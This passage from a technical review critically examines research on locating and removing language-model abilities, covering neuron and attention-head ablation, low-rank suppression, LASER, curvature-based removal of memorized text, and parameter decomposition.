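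Han and colleagues illustrate the double dissociation with a question about how days in a hot car would change a rubber band. When they set the top 5% of language neurons to zero, Qwen2.5-32B got the physics right but made grammatical errors. When they did the same to the top 5% of physical-reasoning neurons, it wrote grammatical sentences but reached wrong conclusions. This is only one question, and they removed 50 times as many neurons as in the main experiment.

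### What minimal pairs leave out

Attribution patching gives a score of zero to a neuron with the same activation on both versions of a problem, however important it is to the answer. It finds only neurons that carry the effect of the item that changed, such as the second number in 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. A neuron might respond to the plus sign in both problems and cause the model to add. Deleting that neuron could ruin the model's arithmetic, but the method would miss it. The method also misses neurons that affect the answer only through their activations at earlier words, because the scores come from the last token.

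The choice of pairs matters most for the language tasks. Five of the eight depend on whether a word is singular or plural, so the neurons they share may deal with grammatical number more than with language in general. Replacing these neurons lowered reasoning performance by only 0.5%, which also suggests this, because many of the reasoning problems are in ordinary English and a model that no longer understood English should fail them. Han and colleagues suggest that language neurons in the early layers interpret a problem before other neurons reason about it, but if reasoning relied heavily on the neurons they replaced, performance should have fallen much more.

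To check whether the tasks themselves create the pattern, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. It answered both versions correctly for 77% of language pairs, but only 3% to 9% of pairs in the three reasoning domains, where guessing would give 25%. In those domains, it usually gave the same answer to both versions. Overlap was 2.7 times as high within domains as across them, compared with 4.4 times on average in the large models. Without the language tasks, GPT-2's ratio fell to 1.6.

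They conclude that the separation between kinds of reasoning appears only in models that can do the tasks. The control makes it less likely that shared wording created the separation. However, a model that gives the same answer to both versions hardly uses the changed item, so its scores on reasoning tasks may be mostly noise. In that case, GPT-2 would show no separation, however it is organized internally. Comparing checkpoints of one large model from before and after it learns to reason would be a better test.

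Low overlap between the components used for different tasks is hard to interpret. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) compared circuits, the sets of components that carry out a task, for ten tasks in five models. Circuits for grammatical tasks overlapped little with those for tasks such as reasoning and recalling facts, but they also overlapped little with one another. By that measure, the models had no single language network. The paper then tested whether one task's circuit could do another task. This test separated grammatical tasks from the rest, which suggests that different components can do similar work.

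### Suppressing an ability with a low-rank change

Instead of choosing neurons, researchers can train a small change to the weights that takes an ability away. Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, did this with LoRA, a method that leaves the original matrix $W_0$ fixed and adds the product of two narrow matrices:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

$B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows. With $r = 2$, as in most of the experiments, the change to each matrix is a sum of two rank-one components. The method can change both attention and MLP matrices.

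The training loss reduces the gap between the log-probabilities of the right answer and a wrong one:

$$L_{\text{target}} = \log p(y^+) - \log p(y^-)$$

Other terms in the loss keep the changes small and sparse, and penalize any effect on the layers' outputs for ordinary text. Fu and colleagues say the aim is to make the two answers equally likely. But the loss as written keeps falling after the wrong answer becomes more likely than the right one. A model that reliably prefers the wrong answer must still be able to tell the two apart, so low accuracy alone doesn't show that the ability is gone.

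They removed five abilities from Llama 3.2 1B, one at a time, by changing the ten components most important to each. One was indirect object identification, working out who receives something in a sentence. They then measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on new questions from a set of 24 tasks.

| Removed ability | Fall in accuracy | Perplexity (11.1 before) | Average on 24 tasks (50% before) |
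|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 20 points | 11.2 | 49% |
| Common sense | 21 points | 11.2 | 47% |
| Indirect object identification | 43 points | 11.2 | 49% |
| Moral reasoning | 28 points | 11.1 | 50% |
| Analogical reasoning | 20 points | 11.1 | 48% |

The side effects on ordinary text were small. In a test on six models with up to 9 billion parameters, removing the neurons behind common sense lowered accuracy by 10 to 38 points but raised perplexity by at most 0.25.

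Other methods did far more damage. Adding noise to the ten components that causal tracing ranked highest for indirect object identification lowered accuracy by 38 points, but it also raised perplexity to 104 and reduced the average score to 4%. This comparison favours SCALPEL because its changes are trained to protect ordinary text and random noise is not. Wang and Veitch found the same kind of problem when they compared locations using an intervention that suited only some of them.

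These results are at best five single dissociations, each between one ability and the average of many others. That average can hide a large loss in a related task, since a two-point fall across 24 tasks could come from one task losing 48 points while the rest stayed the same. Fu and colleagues also scored the target task by comparing the probabilities of two answers, but had the model write its answers for the 24 tasks. Showing a double dissociation would require testing every task after removing each ability, with the same scoring throughout.

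Fu and colleagues also tried ranks of 1, 4 and 8. Higher ranks generally removed abilities less effectively, which they took as support for each ability occupying only a few directions. But a rank-8 change can do anything a rank-2 change can, so the weaker results must come from the training, possibly because the factor $\alpha/r$ shrinks as the rank grows if $\alpha$ stays the same. The experiments show that a low-rank change is enough to suppress an ability, but the ability could still depend on many more directions, just as a small edit can block a fact that the model stores elsewhere.

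### Selective and unselective attention heads

Some abilities depend heavily on a few attention heads. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, searched for such heads with LASSO, a form of regression that gives most heads a weight of zero. Removing one head lowered accuracy on a rhyming task from 65.5% to 46.9%, and removing four lowered it to 28.3%. Performance on other tasks fell by 0.2 and 1.1 points, respectively. Removing five heads lowered accuracy on a cybersecurity task only from 45.9% to 43.3%, and performance on other tasks fell by 0.9 points.

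The rhyming result is a strong single dissociation, but the cybersecurity result is too weak to establish a double dissociation. Rhyming may rely on one operation that a few attention heads perform, while questions about cybersecurity probably draw on many separate facts.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) fits a modular picture less well. It searched for heads whose removal would make a model speak like a person with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. In Broca's aphasia, speech becomes halting and ungrammatical, while in Wernicke's aphasia it stays fluent but makes little sense.

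They trained a classifier on transcripts of patients and healthy speakers who told the story of Cinderella or explained how to make a sandwich. The classifier also learned to recognize garbled model output, so that the search would not mistake it for aphasia. The search then had three steps:

1. Set each attention head's output to zero separately, and rank the heads by how probable the classifier finds the target disorder in the model's answer.
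2. Remove heads in that order until this probability exceeds 50%.
3. Restore any heads that the result doesn't need.

Across 11 models and two topics, this produced Broca-like answers in 15 of 22 cases and Wernicke-like answers in 17. In the 13 cases that had both lesions, the two sets of heads had a total of 517 heads in common, about three times as many as expected by chance. In a typical case, 54% of the heads in the smaller set were also in the other set.

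This overlap is weaker evidence against separate language functions than it seems. To reach either target, a lesion first has to stop the model from sounding like a healthy speaker, and lesioning the same heads may do that in both cases. The search also didn't penalize choosing the same heads for both targets. Elhelo and colleagues had the opposite problem because their procedure forced the masks to differ.

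When the lesioned models answered new questions, only 1 of 184 answers showed the targeted type of aphasia. The lesions still did general harm. On 15 short questions about comprehension and repetition, the typical number of correct answers fell from 8.5 to 4. On two MMLU subjects, the typical lesion cut the probability of the right answer by more than half. The searches found heads whose lesioning gave one particular answer the targeted style, but these results do not show even a single dissociation between the two kinds of language.

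The models did contain information that distinguishes the disorders. The same team averaged the residual stream over patients' transcripts, subtracted the average for healthy speakers, and added the difference to an intact model's residual stream. On new prompts, the targeted disorder appeared in 67 of 153 answers, compared with 1 of 139 for lesions in the same models. Two disorders can thus correspond to different directions in the activations even if no set of heads controls just one of them. Li and Subramani found much more specific effects with single neurons, which also suggests that heads are too coarse a unit.

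### When removal improves a task

All these methods are used to find parts that an ability depends on, but some parts lower a model's performance on a task. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, looked for up to three attention heads whose removal would raise a model's score. They tested removing each head separately, kept the ten whose removal helped most, and tried all pairs and triples of those. They then tested the best combination on questions not used in the search.

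In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model with 576 heads, arithmetic accuracy rose from 70.4% to 83.5% on 1,000 new questions. Scores improved for all 12 combinations of three models and four tests, although some gains were small. On a programming test, SmolLM3 rose from 50.4% to 52.0%, or eight more correct answers out of 500.

Nguyen and colleagues use a simplified model with three attention heads to show how training could produce a harmful head. Two tasks share an input $U$. The correct output doesn't depend on $U$ in task A but includes $aU$ in task B. The model has to give $U$ the same weight in both tasks, so the best compromise is $a/2$. With $a = 2$, the weight is 1 and the squared error is 1 on each task.

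Gradient descent from small random weights provably concentrates each input in a single head. If the head that carries $U$ carries nothing else the tasks need, which happens with probability 4/9, removing it lowers the error on task A from 1 to 0 and raises the error on task B from 1 to 4. Task A improves even though training had found the best compromise between the tasks.

If removing heads improved one task and harmed another, that would be strong evidence, because a single removal could then serve as a double dissociation, with the intact model as the second condition. However, Nguyen and colleagues show the harm to the second task only in the simplified model. Their main results for real models cover only the task that each search tried to improve, so they don't show any dissociation. The removed heads might interfere with arithmetic, or they might only affect how the model presents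 its answers.

Removing larger parts can help too. In *Do All Individual Layers Help?*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the attention weights of one layer at a time to zero in vision-language models. In LLaVA-Next, which has 32 layers, 54.1% of the tasks in the MMMU benchmark improved by more than 5% with at least one of these changes. Some of these gains are probably luck, since 32 layers were tried on each task. In a stricter test, the researchers used a few examples to choose a layer and then removed it for the whole task, which raised Qwen-VL's accuracy on questions about maps by up to 16.6%.

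Removing a layer tended to have similar effects on tasks that require similar skills, such as arithmetic and geometry. But when Liu and colleagues zeroed an MLP layer instead, performance collapsed, and the models often produced incoherent text. Removing a whole MLP layer is therefore too destructive to show which tasks depend on it.

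## Removing directions from a weight matrix

Besides deleting neurons, researchers can remove directions in a weight matrix that don't correspond to any single neuron. If a fact depends on small contributions from hundreds of neurons, one direction that combines them might isolate the fact better than any set of neurons.

The usual way to find such directions is the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one components:

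$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Component $i$ maps the input direction $v_i$ to the output direction $u_i$. The $v_i$ are unit vectors at right angles to one another, and so are the $u_i$. A unit input along $v_i$ produces an output of length $\sigma_i$, so the singular value $\sigma_i$ is the component's strength. Keeping only the $k$ strongest components gives the rank-$k$ matrix closest to the original.

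For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = 3 \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} + 1 \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Removing the weaker component leaves a matrix with 1.5 in every position. This changes both columns but removes neither neuron. The matrix now maps the keys $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ to the same vector, so if they stood for France and Italy, the model would give both countries the same capital.

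### Deleting the weak components

Sharma, Ash and Misra found in *The Truth is in There* (2023) that deleting weak components of a weight matrix can make a model more accurate. Their method, layer-selective rank reduction (LASER), keeps a chosen fraction of the strongest components of one matrix in one layer and deletes the rest, with no further training. They searched for the best matrix, layer and fraction on 20% of each dataset and tested that choice on the other 80%.

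Reducing the MLP input matrix in the last of GPT-J's 28 layers improved its factual recall the most. Keeping 1% of that matrix's 4,096 components (about 40, although the paper also gives the number as 4) raised accuracy on CounterFact from 13.1% to 24.0%. Perplexity on text like the model's training data rose from 4.8 to 5.0. Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose much less, from 35.6% to 37.6%. Reducing early MLP layers generally did harm.

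GPT-J improved similarly when Sharma and colleagues instead zeroed the smallest individual weights in late MLP layers, so the gains don't depend on removing singular directions in particular. The best layer varied from task to task.

They then counted how often each fact's subject and answer appeared together in GPT-J's training text. Most of the facts that LASER corrected were rare, and the intact model had usually answered prompts about them with common words such as "the" or "of". They suggest that the weak components hold conflicting answers, which override facts the model has learned only weakly.

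Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, repeated the experiment on newer models and examined those common words more closely. Given the prompt "Madrid is located in", Pythia-1B assigned a probability of 49.9% to "the" and 7.9% to "Spain". After LASER, the probabilities were 2.7% and 30.0%. But the intact model's full continuation was "the north of Spain", and it predicted "Spain" directly when the prompt ended in "the country of". The intact model therefore already stored the fact, although scoring only the next token would have counted its answer as wrong.

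Chen and colleagues think that MLP layers learn simple associations between neighbouring words, such as "in" and "the", while attention learns to use the rest of the prompt. They tested this by training a two-layer transformer on sequences in which a meaningless token replaced the right answer half the time. The full model predicted that token about half the time, matching its frequency in the training data. With the second MLP layer removed, the model gave the right answer a probability of about 98%.

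Their results on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, also suggest that LASER mostly affects the form of an answer. With one worked example in the prompt, LASER raised the score of Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, from 56.0% to 66.1%. With eight examples, which show the model more clearly what an answer should look like, the score fell from 82.7% to 82.3%. Llama 3.1 8B gained 1.4 points with one example and lost 2.2 with eight.

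A later version of the method, in *Compress to Impress* (2025), again selected the MLP input matrix in GPT-J's last layer for CounterFact. However, removing weak components can also harm a model. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) reports that, in some MLP matrices, removing the weakest tenth of the components did more harm than removing a tenth from the middle of the range.

Strengthening the weak components can help too. Luan, Xu and Xu (2026), in *Spectral Smoothing and Spiking Perturbations Reconfigure Capability Profiles and Selective Task Performance*, changed every singular value in the MLP input and output matrices of five models according to

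$$\sigma_i' = \bar\sigma \left(\frac{\sigma_i}{\bar\sigma}\right)^{1+\alpha}$$

where $\bar\sigma$ is the geometric mean of the matrix's singular values. A negative $\alpha$ brings the strengths closer together, the opposite of what LASER does. With $\alpha = -0.15$, Llama 3.1 8B's score on GSM8K rose from 32.4% to 55.1%, while its score on the general test MMLU-Pro fell from 44.7% to 32.1%.

A single quantity such as the model's overall quality can't explain why one test score rose and the other fell. But the GSM8K prompt included an instruction to answer without reasoning steps, and the altered model may not have followed it. When the prompt included an instruction to reason, no model gained more than 5.7 points.

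### Sorting directions by curvature

The SVD is computed from the matrix alone, so it can't show which directions a model uses often. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) instead sorted directions by how much a change along them would affect the model's predictions.

The curvature of the loss along a direction is the rate at which its slope changes as the weights move that way. In a sharply curved direction, a small change to the weights does a lot of damage, while in a flat one it does very little. The procedure has six steps for each matrix $W$:

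1. Run the model on about 20 million tokens of text like its training data. At each position, record the input $a$ to the matrix and the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the matrix's output.
2. Average these into two matrices, $A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$ for the activations and $G = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$ for the gradients. The paper calls them covariances, although it doesn't subtract the means.
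3. Find the eigenvectors $v_j$ of $A$, with eigenvalues $\mu_j$, and the eigenvectors $u_i$ of $G$, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$.
4. Rewrite the matrix in terms of these vectors, as $W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top$ with $C_{ij} = u_i^\top W v_j$.
5. Give each pair a curvature mass $\lambda_i \mu_j$. Starting from the largest, mark pairs to keep until they make up a chosen share of the total.
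6. Set $C_{ij}$ to zero for all the other pairs and add up what remains to rebuild the matrix.

The product $\lambda_i\mu_j$ approximates the curvature of the expected loss along the direction $u_i v_j^\top$. Adding a small change $\varepsilon\, u_i v_j^\top$ to $W$ changes the matrix's output by $\varepsilon\,(v_j \cdot a)\,u_i$, so the loss changes by about $\varepsilon\,(v_j \cdot a)(u_i \cdot g)$. If the gradients use next tokens drawn from the model's own predictions, as they do here, the curvature equals the average of $(v_j \cdot a)^2 (u_i \cdot g)^2$. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), a method from 2015, replaces this average with the average of $(v_j \cdot a)^2$ times the average of $(u_i \cdot g)^2$, which is $\mu_j \lambda_i$.

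In a two-by-two example, let the $\lambda$ values be 4 and 1 and the $\mu$ values 3 and 1. The four pairs have masses of 12, 4, 3 and 1, for a total of 20. A threshold of 60% keeps only the first pair. The other three coefficients become zero however large they are, because the choice depends on the text that passes through the matrix, not on the coefficients.

### Why memorized text looks flat on average

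Earlier research linked memorization to sharp curvature, whereas this method suppresses memorization by removing flat directions. These results are consistent because the earlier research measured curvature for one training example at a time, while K-FAC averages it over many.

Suppose a model has memorized 1,000 texts and uses a different direction for each. Each text has a curvature of 100 along its own direction, so a small change there would ruin the recitation. The other 999 texts don't use that direction and have no curvature along it, so its average curvature is 0.1. A direction that all the texts use, such as one for grammar, might have a curvature of only 1 for each text, which makes its average 1. The shared direction therefore ranks above every direction for a memorized text, with ten times the average curvature.

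Merullo and colleagues say that the sharp directions of single texts largely cancel in the average. "Are diluted" would be more accurate than "cancel", because the averaged quantities are squares, which can't be negative.

Activations in OLMo-2-7B, whose training data is public, fit this account. At the input to the MLP in layer 22, memorized text produced 23.1% more activation than ordinary text along the flatter half of the directions, while ordinary text produced 26% more than memorized text along the top tenth.

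### What the edit does to recitation

The main edit changed the two input weight matrices of the gated MLP in each of layers 23, 24 and 25 of OLMo-2-7B, keeping 60% of the curvature mass. To test recitation, the researchers collected training passages that the model could continue word for word. The model received 64 tokens and had to produce the next 48 exactly. In a second test, it had to produce the last eight tokens of famous historical quotations.

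They compared the edit with truncating singular values and with BalancedSubnet, an earlier method that trains a mask over individual weights. The mask raises the loss on a set of memorized passages and keeps it low on ordinary text. None of the methods used the quotations for training.

| OLMo-2-7B | Training passages recited exactly | Quotations recited exactly | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
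| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| Singular value truncation | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |

The curvature edit generalized to the quotations far better than BalancedSubnet did. After BalancedSubnet, the model often responded to a memorized passage by repeating the word "measure", so the mask may have trained it to recognize such passages and output nonsense. After the curvature edit, the model's output was usually readable.

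Singular value truncation suppressed recitation almost as well as the curvature edit, with slightly lower perplexity. The curvature edit's advantage was clearer in the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2, which still recited 27.7% of quotations after the curvature edit and 39.6% after truncation.

These results don't show that the passages are gone from the weights. When the researchers shifted where the prompt began in a passage, the edited model's average exact match grew from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. The edited model also still recited the opening of the United States Constitution. This fits the dilution account, because text that appears very often makes up more of the average.

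An image classifier provided a cleaner test, because the researchers knew exactly what it had memorized. They gave 10% of its training images random labels, which it could learn only by memorizing them. Before the edit, the classifier gave 81.6% of these images their random label and 10.5% their correct one. After the edit, it gave 3.5% their random label and 66.5% their correct one. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The classifier could evidently recognize most of the mislabelled images before the edit, but the memorized labels were overriding the correct ones.

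### Recall, arithmetic and reasoning

The edit harmed some abilities more than others. Merullo and colleagues tested the edited model on a range of tasks and divided each score by the unedited model's score.

| Kind of task | Share of original score kept | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% | True-or-false expressions: 76.4% before, 81.2% after |
| Questions with the source in the prompt | 93–99% | TriviaQA with the relevant article: 76.0% before, 72.0% after |
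| Closed-book questions | 74–86% | TriviaQA without the article: 78.0% before, 64.8% after |
| Mathematics | 66–74% | GSM8K: 67.5% before, 44.7% after |
| Recitation | 3–16% | Training passages: 99.9% before, 3.4% after |

The unedited model did about equally well on TriviaQA with and without the article, but the edit lowered its score by 13 points without the article and by only 4 with it.

One GSM8K problem shows that the edit can impair addition while leaving planning and multiplication intact. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. Both the edited and unedited models worked out that Charleston has 80 sheep and Toulouse 160, and both wrote down the sum 20 + 80 + 160. The unedited model correctly answered 260, but the edited model added the numbers incorrectly and answered 220.

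The paper's example of improved reasoning is much less convincing. When asked to evaluate "False or not (True) and False", only the edited model gave the right answer, "False". But it grouped the terms wrongly and evaluated "False or not (True)" as true, and these two mistakes happened to produce the right answer. Scores based only on final answers may therefore overstate how well the edit preserved the model's reasoning.

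The range for logical reasoning also excludes some similar-sounding tasks. Accuracy fell from 62.4% to 39.6% on counting objects and from 70.8% to 62.4% on deciding whether a series of steps leads back to the start. Both tasks involve keeping count, so they may belong with arithmetic.

Merullo and colleagues think that recall and arithmetic depend on specialized directions that few inputs use. They acknowledge that these directions could carry out precise calculations rather than hold memorized sums. *CrispEdit* (2026) treats flat directions as safe to change and uses K-FAC to confine new edits to them, and *CurvDelta* (2026) does the same for learning and unlearning. Whether the directions calculate or memorize, these methods may do little to protect rare facts or arithmetic if the text used to measure curvature contains few examples of them.

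### One edit, one direction of damage

The curvature edit harms recall and arithmetic but largely spares reasoning. This is a single dissociation, so recall and arithmetic could just need more of a resource that all the tasks share. *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (2023) had already found that shrinking a model harms factual recall before it harms the ability to learn from examples in the prompt.

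BalancedSubnet is some evidence against this explanation. It raised perplexity slightly more than the curvature edit did, but the score on TriviaQA without the article fell only from 78.0% to 76.6%, and the GSM8K score fell to 61.0%. Edits that raise perplexity by about this much therefore don't always harm recall and arithmetic most.

Some of the paper's task scores even form a double dissociation:

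| Accuracy | Multi-step arithmetic | Judging whether a sentence about sports is plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 29.2% | 84.0% |
| Curvature edit | 11.6% | 83.2% |
| BalancedSubnet | 27.2% | 66.4% |

The model does better at arithmetic after BalancedSubnet than after the curvature edit, but worse on the sports task, so at least two quantities must be involved. However, these are only two of 27 tasks, picked because they differ so much, and one of the quantities could be how often BalancedSubnet makes the model write nonsense. A better test would be to find an edit that harms logical reasoning but spares closed-book recall, then check it on new tasks.

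Another weakness is how Merullo and colleagues chose the layers. K-FAC needs no examples of memorized text, but they used such examples to decide which layers to edit and how strongly, trying combinations of up to three layers, as they acknowledge in a footnote. They measured the final results on separate passages, so the drop in recitation is real, but it's unsurprising that an edit chosen to suppress recitation harmed it more than anything else. The search didn't directly favour how the other tasks ranked by harm.

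Recitation is also a much stricter test than the others. A model that got each token right 93% of the time, with mistakes independent of one another, would complete all 48 tokens in only about 3% of cases. On the quotations, 16.1% over eight tokens corresponds to about 80% per token. Closed-book answers are usually short, so the gap between recitation and closed-book recall may be far smaller than the figures of 3% and 80% suggest.

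The published task scores also do not show whether sorting by curvature matters, because they cover the curvature edit and BalancedSubnet but not singular value truncation, which suppressed recitation about equally well. If truncation harmed the same tasks, recall and arithmetic might just be sensitive to any large cut in late MLP layers. Another control would be to remove random directions until perplexity reached the same level.

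### Why rare facts can gain or lose

LASER and the curvature edit remove directions that seem unimportant, yet they appear to have opposite effects on rare facts. LASER's gains were mostly on facts that were rare in the training text. After the curvature edit, the model's accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few points. Its accuracy at naming a company's chief executive fell by 78% of its original value.

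The evidence on frequency is weaker for the curvature edit. Sharma and colleagues counted how often individual facts appeared in GPT-J's training text. Merullo and colleagues compared whole relations and ordered them by a rough proxy for frequency, taken from an older model with different training data. Relations also differ in ways other than frequency. For example, companies change their chief executives, so the training text may name several for the same company.

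Both patterns can be real, because the two studies count different changes. LASER's gains come from questions that the intact model got wrong, while the curvature edit's losses come from questions that it got right. A model stores a rare fact weakly, so a small change can either correct the answer or make it wrong. Suppose the right answer, "Spain", scores 4 and "the" scores 5. Deleting a component that adds 2 to "the" corrects the answer. If the right answer for another rare fact leads by 5 to 4, deleting a component that adds 2 to it makes the model answer incorrectly.

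The two methods may also remove different components, though neither paper tested this. A direction that promotes "the" after "in" affects many sentences, so it should have high average curvature even if its singular value is small. In that case, LASER would delete the direction and the curvature edit would keep it. A direction used for one company's chief executive could have a larger singular value but almost no average curvature, so the curvature edit would delete it and LASER would keep it.

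The two edits were also applied to different layers. LASER worked best in GPT-J's last layer, just before the model predicts the next word, while the curvature edit changed layers 23 to 25 of 32, whose output later layers still process. A researcher could separate these explanations by applying both edits to the same layers of OLMo-2, using prompts that rule out answers such as "the", and counting how often each fact appears in the public training data. If LASER then stopped helping with rare facts, its earlier gains probably came from suppressing common words.

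## Splitting all the weights into small functional parts

Parameter decomposition is an attempt to split all of a model's weight matrices into small parts that each do one job, without deciding in advance what the jobs are. A researcher could then check which parts the model uses to complete "The capital of France is" and what else it uses them for. Training a mask, by contrast, requires choosing a fact or task first, and curvature directions show only which parts of a matrix matter for text in general.

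In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed a complete language model this way. The model is small, with four layers and 67 million parameters, but it was trained on ordinary text.

### Four requirements

The parts have to meet four requirements, each of which rules out a useless way of dividing up the weights:

- The parts must add up to the model's weights. Otherwise they might describe some other network that happens to give similar answers.
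- The model must need only a few of them for any one input. If every input needed every part, studying one part separately would explain very little.
- Any set of parts that includes the needed ones must give the same output. Suppose one part adds 3 to the score of "Paris" and another subtracts 3. Deleting both changes nothing, but deleting either one does, so the model uses both.
- Each part must be simple. Without this rule, the whole model would qualify as a single part.

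The third requirement also rules out a trivial solution. For every training sentence, one could invent a part that reproduces the model's output on that sentence alone, then add a leftover part so that all the parts sum to the model's weights. These parts would meet the first two requirements but reveal nothing about how the model works. They fail the third because mixing in the parts for other sentences would spoil the output.

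The two-by-two memory matrix that maps three keys in the plane to one another is the sum of three rank-one components, one for each association. The SVD would split the same matrix into only two components, but at least two of the three keys would then need both. The second requirement favours the split by association because each key then needs only one component.

Deleting components one at a time would not reveal this, because without key 1's component, interference from the other two still gives the right answer a score of 0.5, against −0.25 for its rivals. But deleting all three leaves nothing to produce the answer. The smallest set of components that preserves the right answer, whichever of the others are deleted, contains only key 1's own component.

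### From attributions to an adversary

Attribution-based parameter decomposition, published in 2025, introduced splitting a model into parts that add up to its weights, with only a few parts used for each input. Any part could involve every weight in the model, so storing one could take as much memory as the whole model. Stochastic parameter decomposition, from later that year, reduced the memory needed by building the parts from rank-one components of single matrices. It also trained a second network to predict which components matter for each input, and checked the predictions by shrinking the other components by random amounts.

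These random checks were too weak, because they seldom hit on the most damaging combination. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition without an adversary, an optimizer could make its predictions worse than random by shrinking only components that were supposedly unneeded. Adversarial parameter decomposition uses such an optimizer during training. It works as follows:

1. Write each matrix as a sum of rank-one subcomponents and a remainder, $W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns.
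2. Train a second network to read the model's activations and predict a causal importance $g_c$ for each subcomponent at each token, from 0 (unneeded) to 1 (needed).
3. Multiply each subcomponent by $m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c$, where $r_c$ is between 0 and 1. A needed subcomponent keeps its full strength, while an unneeded one can have any strength from zero to full. The remainder always counts as unneeded.
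4. Run the model with the altered matrices and measure how far its predictions move from the original ones. Do this once with random values of $r_c$, and once with values that an adversary has adjusted by gradient ascent to do as much damage as possible.
5. Adjust the subcomponents and the second network to reduce both kinds of damage, the size of the remainder and the total importance.

They are called subcomponents because one mechanism may need several of them, in different matrices. Some subcomponents handled two unrelated computations, so the researchers added a penalty on frequent use. If a subcomponent is needed for $s$ tokens in a batch, the penalty is roughly $s \log_2(1+s)$. One subcomponent needed for eight tokens has a penalty of 25.4, while two needed for four tokens each have a total penalty of 18.6, so training favours splitting it.

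Giving the adversary complete freedom would make the test too strict. Hundreds of unneeded subcomponents may each add a little noise that normally cancels out, and the adversary could delete only those whose noise is negative, leaving the positive noise to add up. In the final tests, the adversary therefore had to use the same values of $r_c$ for every text in a batch.

### How much of the model the parts explain

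The decomposition used about 10,000 of its 38,912 available subcomponents, and the model needed an average of 205 at each token. The table shows the loss with different subcomponents in place. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

| Subcomponents in place, without the remainder | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
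|---|---|---|
| Original model, for comparison | 2.71 | 100% |
| All of them | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| The needed ones, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with an importance above zero | 2.94 | 11.8% |

The needed subcomponents thus perform like the original model did about an eighth of the way through its training. What is missing could easily include rare facts, because a model can forget many of them with little change in its average loss.

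The lists of needed subcomponents are also incomplete. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are the same, rose from 0.83 after 20 of the adversary's optimization steps to 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how well a good decomposition should resist an adversary.

They compared their method with transcoders, wide networks that imitate a model's MLP layers with only a few units active at a time. When they replaced all four MLP layers, their decomposition increased the loss less than transcoders with the usual training and the same number of active parts did. But the advantage disappeared when the transcoders were also trained on the model's final predictions. The best of these raised the loss by about 0.2 under the conditions it was trained for, compared with about 0.4 for the decomposition.

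The transcoders did much worse in conditions that differed from their training. Some had been trained with each layer receiving the original model's activations. When they received the output of earlier transcoders instead, the loss rose by about 3. The decomposition's loss rose by only 0.3 to 0.4 in every condition. The transcoders had learned to fit both the model's computation and a particular pattern of errors, so a low loss alone was poor evidence that they worked the same way as the model.

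It is less clear whether the subcomponents are the model's real parts. Across training runs with different random seeds, the best-matching input and output vectors had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5, compared with 0.13 for untrained vectors and 0.81 for ordinary single-layer transcoders. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that several decompositions may be equally faithful to the model. If so, a fact's "location" could depend partly on which run a researcher used, as it did with learned masks.

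### Attention spread over several heads

The method also splits attention matrices, and its subcomponents can extend over several heads. Because the query and key matrices are sums, the attention score between two tokens in one head is a sum over pairs of subcomponents:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{c,\,c'} (v_c \cdot x)\,\left(u_c^\top R\, u_{c'}\right)(v_{c'} \cdot x')$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the inputs to attention at the current and the earlier token, $c$ and $c'$ index the query and key subcomponents, and $R$ is a rotation that depends on the distance between the tokens.

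In the second layer, one such pair makes the model attend to recent tokens. The query subcomponent matters at 96.7% of tokens and the key subcomponent at 99.8%. Most of this behaviour comes from one head, but deleting the query subcomponent reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. Deleting any other query subcomponent barely changed average attention. Removing the main head would therefore remove only some of this behaviour, along with whatever else the head does.

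### How the model predicts "her"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 58.6%. To find out how, Bushnaq and colleagues kept the subcomponents fixed and searched for the ones necessary for this prediction. The search, which included an adversary, left 150 subcomponents.

They then traced the strongest influences backwards from "her" and found two pathways. In the first, subcomponents of the first MLP layer read the embedding of "princess" and write a signal that the word is female. Attention in the last layer copies this signal to "lost", where a subcomponent of the attention output matrix raises the score of "her". Deleting that subcomponent changed the top prediction to "his". The second pathway responds to the verb "lost" and raises the scores of pronouns in general through the third MLP layer.

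This resembles Geva and colleagues' account of factual recall, in which early MLP layers add properties to a subject and attention later extracts one of them. The MLP subcomponent that writes the female signal is also active on women's names, other text about women and some unrelated scientific text, so deleting it would presumably affect many words besides "princess".

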